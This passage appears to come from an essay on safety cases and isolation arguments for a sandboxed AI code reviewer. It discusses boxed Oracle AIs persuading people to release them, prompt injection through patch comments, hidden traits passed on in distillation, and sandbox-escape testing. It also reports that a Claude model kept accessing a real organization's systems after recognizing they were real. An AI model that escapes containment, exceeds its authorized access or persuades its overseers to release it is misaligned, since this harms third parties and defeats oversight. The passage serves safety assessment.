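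The filter does little for the company because outsiders see only verdicts and explanations, so few of them could get the reviewer to write malware even if it knew how. The main exception is someone who steals the weights, and a thief could restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. The company would probably do better to let the reviewer learn about malware and rely on the sandbox to contain the reviewer. If the company keeps the filter, it should run a conventional malware scanner on every patch or give the reviewer reference material on malware at the start of each session. Either way, it should test the reviewer on patches that contain known malicious code before relying on its approvals.

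## People and systems that use the output

The company's build system acts on the reviewer's approvals without reading the patches. It is a downstream consumer, which is a person, program or model that acts on a system's output. The company's precautions limit what the reviewer can reach, remember and know, but the reviewer's verdict is meant to leave the sandbox. Its effects then depend on who or what receives it.

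Suppose a system produces an output y. Write U(y) for how well things turn out afterwards, and U(∅) for how well they would have turned out if the system had produced nothing. The output can do no harm if

U(y) ≥ U(∅) for every y that the system could produce.

The system is useful only if U(y) > U(∅) for some of the outputs it produces. If nobody acts on the output, U(y) always equals U(∅), so the system is perfectly safe but useless. Once the build system acts on the verdicts, a correct approval leads to a better outcome than no output would, and a wrong approval leads to a worse one. Both approvals are the same word sent over the same channel. The company can narrow that channel to one bit, but closing it would leave the company without a reviewer.

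### The question-answering AI in a box

People worried about superintelligent machines studied this problem years before there were language models to contain. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined an "Oracle AI", which acts in the world only by answering questions. The hope was that a system with flawed goals could do little damage if people isolated it and only asked it questions. They concluded that such a system might be safer than an unrestricted one but could still be dangerous.

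The main objection was that answers influence people. The people who question an Oracle can also open its box, and an Oracle with the goal of getting out could try to persuade them to do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had tested this in 2002 by playing the boxed AI in two text conversations. Both opponents had expected to keep the AI in, but they let it out. Yudkowsky kept the conversations private and lost two of three later games, so this is weak evidence about how a trained guard would behave. Still, it is enough that a safety case needs to support any claim that staff would never agree to let the system out.

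An Oracle can cause harm without escaping if people act on its answers. A hospital might ask how to shorten its waiting lists and adopt a plan with a harmful side effect that the Oracle predicted but didn't mention. A plan that was harmful by mistake would do the same damage. In both cases the Oracle stays contained, so a safety case that claims only containment would still be correct.

In the Oracle debate, the imagined user was usually a cautious person who asked the machine questions and thought about its answers. Today many users of a model's output are other systems.

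### A person who reads advice

Advice can do harm when someone believes it and acts on it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in a New York federal court, lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, and it had answered yes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

ChatGPT had no connection to the court's systems, but a lawyer with the right to file documents filed its text there. The assumption that his review was independent of the model failed because he used ChatGPT to check its own output.

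The hospital company's developers are in a similar position when they read the reviewer's explanations. A developer who doubts an approval and asks the reviewer to justify it will get a fluent justification whether the approval was right or wrong.

### A program that runs the output

A person may notice that an answer is odd, but a program usually does what its input specifies. The damage then depends on the program's permissions.

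OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers cases where developers pass a model's output to other software without sufficiently checking or cleaning it. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, treats this as a separate weakness from people's overreliance on AI. Anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the output, so the model becomes a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, and gives that person indirect access to whatever the receiving software can do.

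LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications around language models, had a flaw of this kind in 2023. Its calculator component had a model translate a question into Python code, then ran whatever the model returned. This was safe only if the model always returned arithmetic, but someone who controlled the question could get other code to run on the machine. The developers later switched to an evaluator that handles only mathematical expressions. The change didn't make the model more trustworthy, but the most harm it can now do through the calculator is to return a wrong number.

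The company's build system is fairly safe in this respect because it recognizes only two verdicts. The explanations are riskier. If an internal web page displays them to developers and one quotes code from a malicious patch, the developer's browser may run that code. This is cross-site scripting, one of the consequences OWASP lists. The company can prevent it by having the page display every explanation as plain text.

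### Another model that reads the output

A model that takes another model's output as input can repeat errors and follow instructions in that output. In the Hugging Face incident, the credentials that one agent posted became dangerous only because other agents could act on them and treated one another's messages as help with their tasks.

Suppose the hospital company has a second model summarize each week's explanations for the head of engineering. An outsider submits a patch with a comment saying that the security team has approved a certain software package. The reviewer correctly rejects the patch and quotes the comment to explain why. The summarizing model may then report the package as approved, because the attack reached it through the reviewer's output. As with the false summaries in protected email agents, a policy on what the models may do wouldn't prevent this, since neither model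 takes a forbidden action.

### A training process that learns from the output

Developers often train one model on text that another wrote, a practice called distillation. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that this text can pass on traits that don't appear anywhere in it. Their best-known experiment works like this:

1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love an animal, such as owls.
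2. The teacher continues thousands of short sequences of numbers.
3. A program throws out every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. The researchers fine-tune a "student", which starts as a copy of the same base model, on the remaining sequences. The student never sees the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often picks the same animal as its teacher. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a student on 25,800 examples from a teacher with a preference for cats, and the student named the cat 87% of the time. That preference is harmless, but Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) say in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* that misalignment can pass to a student in the same way. They point out that a politically biased model could pass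 on its bias through computer code or mathematical reasoning.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain why the subject of the data matters so little. As Egan and colleagues state it, a single small enough training step on any output from the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. A simplified version takes only a few lines. Let w be the starting weights that both models share, and let w + d be the teacher's weights, where d is small. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd, where J is a matrix recording how much each weight affects the output. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

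Δ = ηJᵀJd.

The overlap between this change and the teacher's own change is

d · Δ = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

The overlap is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, even if the input is about numbers and d is about owls. If the student starts from different weights, the difference between the two outputs is no longer Jd, and the argument fails. The theorem concerns a teacher whose weights have changed. A teacher that has only received an instruction still has its original weights, so the theorem only partly explains the owl experiment.

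Experiments generally show that a shared origin matters. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a survey of research on training with synthetic data, reports that researchers do not observe the effect when teacher and student come from different starting models. Feng and colleagues, however, found weak transfer in such cases. A developer who distils from an unrelated model is therefore much better protected, though not completely.

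Researchers disagree about how reliable the effect is. The 87% came from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. When Feng and colleagues trained all the weights on the same data, the student named the cat only 3% of the time. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded from similar results that the effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA. They found that it was strongest for medium-sized additions and disappeared in full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues attribute the medium-size peak to problems in the earlier experiments. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each size, the smallest additions transferred the trait best, and fully fine-tuned students needed orders of magnitude more data to pick it up. I think "artifact" is therefore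 the wrong word, since LoRA is a standard way to fine-tune a model and developers keep adding data.

Another result from Nief and colleagues is more worrying for anyone who tests models. They fine-tuned one of Alibaba's Qwen models on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using an opening line that identified the student as ChatGPT. When they tested the student with the same opening line, 97.9% of its answers about its preferences mentioned wolves. With Qwen's standard opening line, only 0.9% did, compared with 8.9% before training. A tester who used only the standard line would conclude that nothing had passed from the teacher. Results also depend on the type of question. Feng and colleagues report that many students answer "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet mention the teacher's animal when answering everyday requests.

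Filtering the data by meaning doesn't help much, because there is no meaning to find. Most other defences require the developer to know which trait to look for. Egan and colleagues try to remove that requirement by having the teacher write several datasets for unrelated tasks and fine-tuning a fresh copy of the base model on each. They then compare the resulting changes in the weights. For any direction v in which the weights can move, they calculate

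inconsistency of v = (variance of the movement along v) / (average movement along v)².

Each task needs different skills, so the movement towards any one skill varies from dataset to dataset, but the movement towards the trait barely varies because the trait is in everything the teacher writes. The developer can exaggerate the most consistent direction, see what the model starts to talk about, and remove that direction if it is unwelcome. This worked for animal preferences across seven tasks. But the method returns a direction even when there is no trait, so the developer can use it to decide what to investigate, but not to certify that a teacher has no such trait.

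The hospital company would meet the condition on shared origin without trying, because it would be natural to train next year's reviewer from the same base model, using this year's explanations with the wrong ones removed. If this year's reviewer gives too much weight to comments that sound official, next year's may too, even if none of the remaining explanations mentions such a comment. Nobody has tested whether this particular habit transfers. If it did, the sandbox could work perfectly and the habit would still get out through the training data an engineer copied.

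### Checking the result instead of trusting its source

The best reply to all of this is that a consumer can protect itself if it can check the result, because it then doesn't need to know whether the source was honest, competent or under attack.

Mathematics has gone furthest with this. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in the field, because no researcher can personally verify every result. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, reduces the problem. An author writes a proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks it. Let C(s, p) = 1 mean that the kernel accepts p as a proof of the statement s. The kernel is sound if

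C(s, p) = 1 only when s is true.

A reader who believes s only when C(s, p) = 1 will then never believe a false statement, whoever or whatever wrote p. A malicious model can waste the reader's time or fail to deliver a proof, but it can't do anything worse through the proof. Apart from the resources the check uses, this reader meets the condition U(y) ≥ U(∅) without relying on the sandbox, and still benefits whenever a proof passes.

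On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with progress on 372 problems, which gave mathematicians a lot to check. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. The error invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two.

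About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the withdrawn ones did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. This is very weak evidence about error rates, because the other 55% had no code and a single error would probably be in one of them by chance. The better reason to value the code is that Lean's kernel won't accept a proof broken by a sign error.

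Some ordinary software can have the same protection. In de Moura (2026), *Lean*, the language's creator describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved the new version correct for every possible input. Compression is a good subject for such a proof because much of the requirement fits on one line:

decompress(compress(x)) = x for every file x.

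A hospital that used the library would have no reason to ask which AI had written it.

### What a check leaves out

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means what people think it means. Xena gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no natural numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake is harmless, because the kernel would reject any proof of the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is worse, because the kernel accepts the proof and readers believe it establishes more than it does. This could have happened with the empty safety condition in Moon and Varshney's experiment.

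Something similar can happen even when no one makes a mistake. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, Xena found about 38 where the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper settles Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw that a paper "had Lean code" could easily assume it did.

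Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. In 2026, an AI system produced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the hardest groups.

The checker also belongs to the trusted base. Lean's kernel had a soundness bug in 2026, which meant it could accept a proof of something false. De Moura's response is to keep the kernel small and let people export proofs to independent checkers. Anderson similarly wanted a reference monitor small enough to analyse completely. Running a check also takes some care. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at 13 million lines of AI-written Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem, he first put the code in a sandbox because it could in principle have deleted his files. His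 computer then ran out of memory, and he had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores before he could confirm that the code compiled. He needed both the sandbox to protect his files and the kernel to check the proof.

A proof that passes checking may still contain hidden data, since most theorems have many valid proofs and the model chooses which one to write. Proof checking therefore supports claims about integrity and correctness but not about confidentiality.

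The most serious limit is that most outputs have no complete checker. The hospital company could require every patch to its dose calculator to come with a proof that the program never recommends more than a stated maximum. This useful guarantee would hold even if an attacker controlled the reviewer. But the program could always recommend half the dose a patient needs without violating the rule. To rule that out, someone would have to write down the right dose for every patient, including those with several illnesses whose doctors disagree. Advice is even harder to check, because there is no formal specification of when a patient should have an operation or when a manager should trust a supplier.

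People can check what programs can't, but their time is expensive. Suppose that checking an output costs k, doing the work from scratch costs w, and a share q of outputs pass. Someone who checks everything and redoes whatever fails spends k + (1 − q)w on average. This saves money only if

k < qw.

For a Lean proof, k is mostly computer time, and w may be years of a mathematician's work. For a patch, an engineer has to understand both the change and the code around it, which is most of the work of reviewing it. If checking costs 90% as much as a full review and 80% of the reviewer's verdicts pass, the company would save money by dropping the reviewer. But it is more likely to keep the reviewer and let the checks become superficial, which would make the approvals depend on the model again.

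Mathematicians can also tolerate finding an error late. OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts within a day, and as far as anyone knows, the error injured nobody. A hospital can withdraw faulty software just as fast, but by then a pump may already have given a patient the wrong dose.

### Where the boundary falls

A safety case has to define what counts as the system. For an isolation argument, the natural choice is the model and its sandbox, because the isolation surrounds them. With that boundary, every consumer of the output is part of the environment, and the case can be correct without mentioning any of them. The table shows what the hospital company could claim with three different boundaries, if it had the evidence.

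| What the boundary includes | What the company could claim | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| The model and its sandbox | Only verdicts and explanations get out | Everything that anyone does with them |
| Also the developers and the build system | No patch ships without an approval | Faults that show up only on a ward |
| Also the hospitals | Approved patches do not injure patients | Later models trained on the explanations |

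When two safety cases split the work, the first has to guarantee what the second assumes. The case for the reviewer might guarantee only that every output is either "approve" or "reject", while the case for the build system assumes that every approved patch is safe. Both documents could pass inspection even though nobody has shown that an approved patch is safe. The gap is hard to see because both documents use the word "approved", first to describe a message and then to describe a patch.

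A boundary can also become too narrow when someone finds a new use for the output, even if nobody changes the reviewer. For example, the head of engineering might ask for a weekly summary, and a colleague might decide to use the explanations as training data. The reviewer then has two new consumers that its safety case doesn't cover.

If the company widens the boundary, it needs evidence that it doesn't control. Whether a wrong approval injures anyone may depend on whether nurses compare the software's dose with the doctor's order before they start a pump. Nurses on some wards will do this every time, and on others only when the ward is quiet. The company can find out only by asking the hospitals, and the answer may change when a ward loses staff.

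## How a reviewer tests the hidden assumptions

Suppose the hospital company asks an assessor, a person who examines safety cases, to check its two claims about the AI code reviewer. The company hands over its diagram of the sandbox, its deletion policy and the list of texts it left out of training. All of this may be accurate, but the company collected it to support the claims, and it wouldn't have collected evidence about assumptions it hadn't noticed making. So the assessor has to start from the ways the claims could be false.

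### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The Nimrod had a safety case, which its authors had finished the year before, and *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, looked into why it had missed the danger. A passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* says that the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. (By the rule of thumb from Bloomfield and Rushby, 30 years of successful flying, taken alone, gives about even odds of another 30.)

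Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the manufacturers had written the safety case and that nobody at the Nimrods' home base had taken part, and very few people there knew it existed. When officials signed it off, 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

The inquiry found a dozen common faults in military safety cases. One was that authors argued that a system was safe instead of examining why it might not be, which made the documents self-fulfilling prophecies. Another was that auditors looked at the process and not the substance. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who complained that audits "tended to chase paper trails" and didn't check what was happening in practice. An assessor could make the same mistake at the hospital company by confirming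 that an engineer had signed the sandbox policy without finding out whether the sandbox had a network connection.

The inquiry recommended the name "risk cases" to keep people focused on the danger. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the Ministry of Defence reviewed the idea and rejected it. A new name would probably not have changed much. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, proposes changing the work itself by having developers stop after each step of the argument and write down what could be wrong with it, while they can still alter the design.

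### Criticism of AI safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* finds a related weakness in the safety cases that researchers have drafted for frontier AI. Most of them justify releasing a finished model on the grounds that the developer tested it and found nothing alarming. In aviation, tests are one step among many, and an aircraft is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development. The paper warns that AI developers could produce "paper safety", documents that rubber-stamp a decision already made, although it accepts that the researchers do not intend this and that their testing is rigorous.

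It also discusses an objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. The paper's reply is that a safety case is supposed to involve collecting, from the start of development onwards, evidence about risks.

Isolation arguments avoid part of this criticism because they rest on design decisions. But they too become paper safety if a company diagrams its sandbox once and never compares the diagram with the system again.

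AI has made convincing paperwork easier to produce, and Barrett and colleagues are concerned that AI-generated documents can look coherent when no human understands the system. They propose that the decision-maker demonstrate an ability to explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it, and also list what they don't understand. Barrett and colleagues have devised tests for this but have not yet tried them on anyone. An assessor could still use the idea by asking the company's head of engineering to predict what a review would do if the package service failed halfway through, then checking the prediction by switching the service off in a test copy.

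### Three kinds of defeater

Engineers call a specific reason for doubting a safety case a defeater. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) includes doubts about both the evidence and what follows from it, and classifies defeaters by what they attack. It uses the example of arguing that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird.

- A **rebutting** defeater attacks the claim. Tweety is a penguin.
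- An **undermining** defeater attacks the evidence. Tweety is a bat.
- An **undercutting** defeater attacks the step from the evidence to the claim. Tweety belongs to a species that flies but is too young to do it.

The hospital company argues that its code cannot leak because the sandbox has no network access. Finding the code on a competitor's computer would rebut the claim. Learning that the company tested last year's sandbox would undermine the evidence. The reviewer's explanations leave the sandbox without using the network, which undercuts the argument. People who make isolation arguments tend to miss this last kind of doubt because it is still true that the sandbox has no network access.

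Goodenough and colleagues base a method on removing such doubts, and engineers now usually call it eliminative argumentation. In this method, confidence in a claim grows only when someone removes a reason for doubting it, so a successful test adds no confidence until the developer can say which doubt it removes. If people have identified n doubts and removed i of them, the confidence is written i|n and read as "i out of n".

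Goodenough and colleagues apply this to the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. An expert review that found no ambiguities and logs with no user errors remove four of six doubts about the claim. The two that remain are that the people in the trial, or its conditions, might have been unusual, so the confidence is 4|6. This is not a probability of two-thirds, and Goodenough and colleagues care much more about which doubts are left than how many. For example, engineers had dealt with 60% of the risks on the Nimrod aircraft, but the critical one was among the other 40%.

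BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, used eliminative induction for a certification in 2018. Auditors had already accepted several of its conventional cases, and the company judged that the new method made its case more honest.

### Doubts about a proof

Even a mathematical proof has defeaters. Goodenough and Weinstock (2015), in *Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World*, list the main ones: the proof may contain a mistake, the theorem may not express the property that people care about, and the mathematical model may not match the real system.

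Goodenough and Weinstock illustrate the mismatch with a triangle. Pythagoras' theorem proves that a right-angled triangle with short sides of 3 and 4 has a long side of 5. Suppose somebody needs to be 99% confident that the long side of a real triangle is within 0.02 of 5. They have measured each short side to within 0.02 and the angle to within one degree, both with 99% confidence. Goodenough and Weinstock calculate that these measurements give 99% confidence that the long side is within 0.05 of 5, but only 66% confidence that it is within 0.02. The claim therefore fails even though the theorem is correct. Most of the error comes from the angle, so measuring the sides again would hardly help.

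They also suggest ways to test whether a model is credible. One is to check that trivial facts about the system can be proved in the model, for example that every state the system can enter is reachable. Another is to check whether engineers failed to prove the property for an earlier design and then changed the design until they could, which would show that the proof is at least capable of failing. Moon and Varshney's empty safety condition would have failed a test like this, because no design could have violated it.

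### A procedure in five steps

An assessor can turn these ideas into a routine.

1. Restate "the design prevents X" as a property, an asset, an adversary and a boundary.
2. Draw every channel across that boundary.
3. Write at least one defeater for each premise of the argument.
4. Decide what observation would show the premise to be false, and make that observation.
5. List the changes that reopen the case.

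The claim "cannot leak our code" becomes "outsiders who submit patches cannot learn the contents of the private code from anything that leaves the company." The claim "cannot harm hospitals" covers several properties and needs a separate statement for each, only some of which involve an adversary.

The boundary needs the most care. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that many of the worst recent failures of complex systems came from unexpected interactions between components that worked correctly, and that such failures often result from drawing the boundary too narrowly. They cite a study of a prescription drug monitoring system that uses machine learning, in which researchers found previously unrecognized hazards once they included the people and institutions around the software.

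To draw the channels, the assessor can begin with the company's diagram and then look for what it leaves out:

- **Outputs:** verdicts, explanations, error messages, and the time each review takes.
- **Shared services:** the package service, the test machine, the code repository and any caches.
- **Logs:** what they record, where the copies go and who can read them.
- **Updates:** how new software and new model weights get into the sandbox, and what opens while they do.
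- **Vendors:** anyone outside the company who hosts, repairs or monitors part of the system.
- **Staff:** the people who read explanations, copy files or can change the settings.

The engineers on call at night are worth asking first. They may know about a connection that somebody opened during an outage and never closed, just as the ground crews at the Nimrods' base knew more about the aircraft than the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case.

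The table lists the six premises of an isolation argument and shows the other steps applied to the code reviewer. The defeaters follow a convention from Goodenough and colleagues and begin with "unless".

| Premise | Defeater | Observation | Change that reopens the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list of channels is complete | Unless two reviews share a cache | Leave a harmless marker in one review and look for it in the next | A new tool or shared service |
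| Something enforces every limit | Unless the network opens during updates | Try to reach a company server at start-up, during reviews and during updates | New maintenance routines |
| The built system matches the description | Unless someone changed a firewall setting | Test the running system from inside and compare its settings with the approved ones | Every new installation |
| Permitted outputs cannot cause the harm | Unless one wrong approval is enough | Submit known faults in a test build and see what stops them | A new consumer of the output |
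| The trusted base withstands this adversary | Unless this model can find a flaw in the sandbox | Have this model look for one, under supervision and inside a second sandbox | A new model or a newly published flaw |
| All of this stays true | Unless changes bypass the safety team | Pick ten recent changes and see whether anyone checked them against the case | New staff or the end of the approved period |

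A successful test connection disproves the premise, but a failed one shows only that this route was closed at that moment or that the test didn't work. To rule out a faulty test, the assessor can first run it in a copy of the sandbox with the network deliberately left open and confirm that it reports the connection.

### Answering and recording doubts

Hawkins describes five ways to respond to a challenge, using an insulin pump as the example. The developer can rebut the challenge, for example with tests showing that nobody can tamper with the pump after it leaves the factory. The developer can also change the design or the argument. A doubt about whether a document is accurate may call for a separate argument about how people produced it. If the doubt concerns how nurses use the pump, the hospital has to answer it. Some doubts, such as whether there is a hazard nobody has thought of, can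 only be addressed by monitoring. In the example, reports of allergic reactions to the pump's materials show that the list of hazards was incomplete, so the developer adds the missing hazard and has to ask what else is missing.

Hawkins would keep challenges in the safety case after the developer has answered them, so that readers can see that somebody looked for problems. In *Defeater Cards* (2026), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues propose a standard record for this purpose, based on a survey of 46 papers. Each card states who identified the challenge and how, which version of the system it applies to, why it matters, how severe it is, what the developer did about it, what risk remains and what would make someone look at it again. So far they have tried the cards on only two systems.

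The reopening conditions are easy to neglect because people write them when the system is working. Barrett and colleagues raise three timing problems for RobotCorp, their fictional robot maker, that also apply to the hospital company. People need time to respond after they detect a problem, the model may become more capable during the period the safety case covers, and faulty code may already be in products that customers are using. Patches that the code reviewer approved stay in use after it is switched off. The company therefore needs a list of which patches each version approved, so that it can also reopen those approvals if it finds a defect in the reviewer.

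### The seL4 list of assumptions

The developers of seL4 have published a good example of what a company could disclose. seL4 is a microkernel, a very small operating-system core that keeps programs apart, and its developers have mathematical proofs that its code meets its specification. In seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, they list what has to be true for those proofs to apply to a real machine. Among other things, they assume that:

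- about 340 lines of assembly code in the version for ARM processors are correct;
- about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state;
- the hardware works as the model predicts and nobody has tampered with it;
- devices that can write directly to memory are absent or behave properly;
- the model of the hardware includes every channel that information can flow through.

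They write of the last assumption, "We know this not to be the case". The proof does not cover timing channels, so its conclusion that secrets do not leak holds only for the channels in the model. They add that only the confidentiality proof needs this assumption, not the proofs of integrity and correct operation.

The admission that this premise is false is probably the most useful line on the page. Customers can learn from it that the proof is not enough if they want to keep secrets from other programs on the same machine, but that the problem doesn't affect them if they only need to stop one program from corrupting another. The page also identifies weaker assurance in part of the reasoning about memory, where readers have to trust that the developers found all the necessary conditions because the proof checker does not force the list to be complete. Since not every proved property is available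 on every platform, the seL4 project keeps a separate list of the configurations it has verified.

The hospital company could write its own list in this form. One entry might read: "We assume that one review cannot be used to infer data from another on the same processor. Only the confidentiality claim needs this assumption, and we have not tested it." The developers of seL4 describe their list as exhaustive, which is plausible for a small kernel, but the company could not honestly say the same about a system that depends on vendors, staff and a language model.

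### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 30, 2026) reports three incidents, in six runs, in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. The earliest happened in April.

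The tests used environments belonging to Irregular, a company that evaluates models for Anthropic. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them with access. Anthropic attributes the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew about it, and neither did the two affected organizations that Anthropic had contacted by the time it published.

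The false premise was that the built system matched its description. The control that everyone relied on was missing, whereas in the OpenAI incident models had to get past controls. A better sandbox design would not have helped, because the design already excluded internet access.

The false description also weakened another possible safeguard, the models' own restraint. A model that has been told it is in a simulation has a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise, and for most of each run these models did. That only partly excuses them, because the oldest of the three, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was real and continued. The newest, an unreleased research model, stopped when it reached that conclusion, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic cautions against reading much into the three cases, which were not a controlled comparison. By the end of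 August, it was attributing the incidents to the models' motivated reasoning and recklessness as well as to poor operational security.

Reading transcripts was a poor way to find the fault. Anthropic's August follow-up, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), says the company had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the runs had finished. If six of 141,006 runs show a problem, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 4% chance of including at least one of them. A 95% chance would require sampling about 39% of the transcripts, or roughly 55,000. Trying to open a connection from inside each environment would have been far quicker and would have revealed the fault before any model did. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the runs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

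The follow-up concedes that Anthropic had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify that configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape, with people watching closely, no internet access and ideally a second sandbox around the first. Prompts should set boundaries with instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than statements about the environment, because an instruction still applies when a misconfigured machine has made such a statement false.

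Anthropic checked its recent internal evaluations and found other misconfigurations that models had used, none of which led to a compromise outside the sandbox. The open connection at Irregular was therefore not an isolated case. All of this comes from Anthropic's own account, and in August it was still planning an independent review by METR. Whoever was to blame, people who rely on a boundary have to test it on the running system, because everyone involved can sincerely believe a boundary exists when it doesn't.

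### Which doubts to examine first

A reviewer can always raise another doubt, because each observation depends on a measuring tool, the tool depends on a computer, and somebody can doubt the computer. A company might therefore object that this procedure never ends. Goodenough and colleagues agree that doubts are unlimited in principle, but they say people stop in practice when a further doubt is no longer credible. They say their method only makes that decision visible so that others can question it.

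This leaves the company to decide what is credible, and it has a reason to stop early. Ranking the doubts makes the decision easier to defend. Let q be the chance that an assumption is false, s the chance of serious harm if it is, and c the cost of checking it. The assessor can then start with the assumptions for which

q × s / c

is largest. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a firewall setting is wrong, a 10% chance of a serious leak if it is, and a check takes a tenth of a day. The score is 0.02. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the processor has an undiscovered flaw, a 0.1% chance that anyone would use it against this company, and an investigation takes 250 working days. The score is 0.0000002, which is 100,000 times smaller. All six inputs are guesses, but they would have to be badly wrong to change the order. Where two scores are close, the guesses can't settle the matter, and the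 assessor may as well check both.

The reviewer should use some judgement when applying the formula. It gives all serious harms equal weight, so the reviewer should rank a doubt about injured patients above a similar doubt about stolen code. An assumption that several safeguards share, such as the one about the package service in the OpenAI incident, should also rank higher, because if it fails, all of those safeguards fail together.

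A low score may also mean only that checking is expensive, not that the doubt has gone away. In that case, the company should list the assumption openly, as seL4's developers do, or change the design so that nothing important depends on it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* recommends applying to AI the principle in British safety law that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, the person responsible may accept the remaining risk once the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

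Ranking also keeps the safety case readable. Haddon-Cave criticized military safety cases for giving minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, which made the catastrophic ones hard to pick out. Hawkins likewise tells developers to leave out trivial challenges, and adds that finding no significant challenge at some step is an acceptable result.

### The code reviewer assessed

The assessor can now compare the company's three precautions with what each might protect.

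| Precaution | Confidentiality | Integrity | Correctness | Downstream harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox without network access | Closes the direct route out, but not verdicts, explanations, logs or shared services | No protection for the verdict, because the patch has to come in | None | Keeps a hijacked review away from other machines, but approved patches still ship |
| Nothing kept after a session | Protects one outsider's patch from another, but not the private code, which every session loads | Confines a corrupted review to one session, unless its text returns through the repository | None, and the reviewer cannot notice patterns across sessions | None once a bad patch has shipped |
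| No malware in the training data | None, because copying code takes no expertise | None | May make malicious patches harder to recognize | Slightly limits misuse of the model, until someone retrains it |

The precautions do most for confidentiality, and none of them protects availability.

Suppose the assessor then makes the observations and gets these results, which are invented for illustration. The sandbox has no connection during reviews, but one opens during the weekly update. A marker left in one review turns up in the next because both use the same package cache. The search tool can open a file that contains an encryption key. The company fixes all three problems. It also stops sending explanations to outsiders and instead sends them one of two fixed messages exactly an hour after they submit a patch. If the reviewer crashes or runs out of time, the outsider receives the rejection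 message.

The assessor also gives the reviewer 300 ordinary patches with known faults, and the reviewer approves none of them. If its true error rate were 1%, it would approve none only about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, so its error rate for faults like these is probably below 1%. Another 100 faulty patches contain comments addressed to the model, and the reviewer approves four. If attempts are independent and each works 4% of the time, an attacker who keeps resubmitting has an even chance of getting a faulty patch approved within 17 attempts, and would also learn which comments work best.

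The evidence supports a narrower version of "cannot leak our code":

> An outsider who submits a patch and sees only our reply learns at most one bit about our private code from that reply. At 10,000 patches a year, this adds up to at most 1,250 bytes. The reviewer cannot open the files where we keep passwords and keys. We tested the current sandbox with the current model and found no other way out. We have not tested for leaks through the processor, and we rely on our staff not to pass on the explanations.

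The part about keys is essential, because 1,250 bytes can hold 39 encryption keys of 256 bits each. The claim lapses if the company changes the model, the sandbox or the reply, and the company would have to repeat the tests before making it again.

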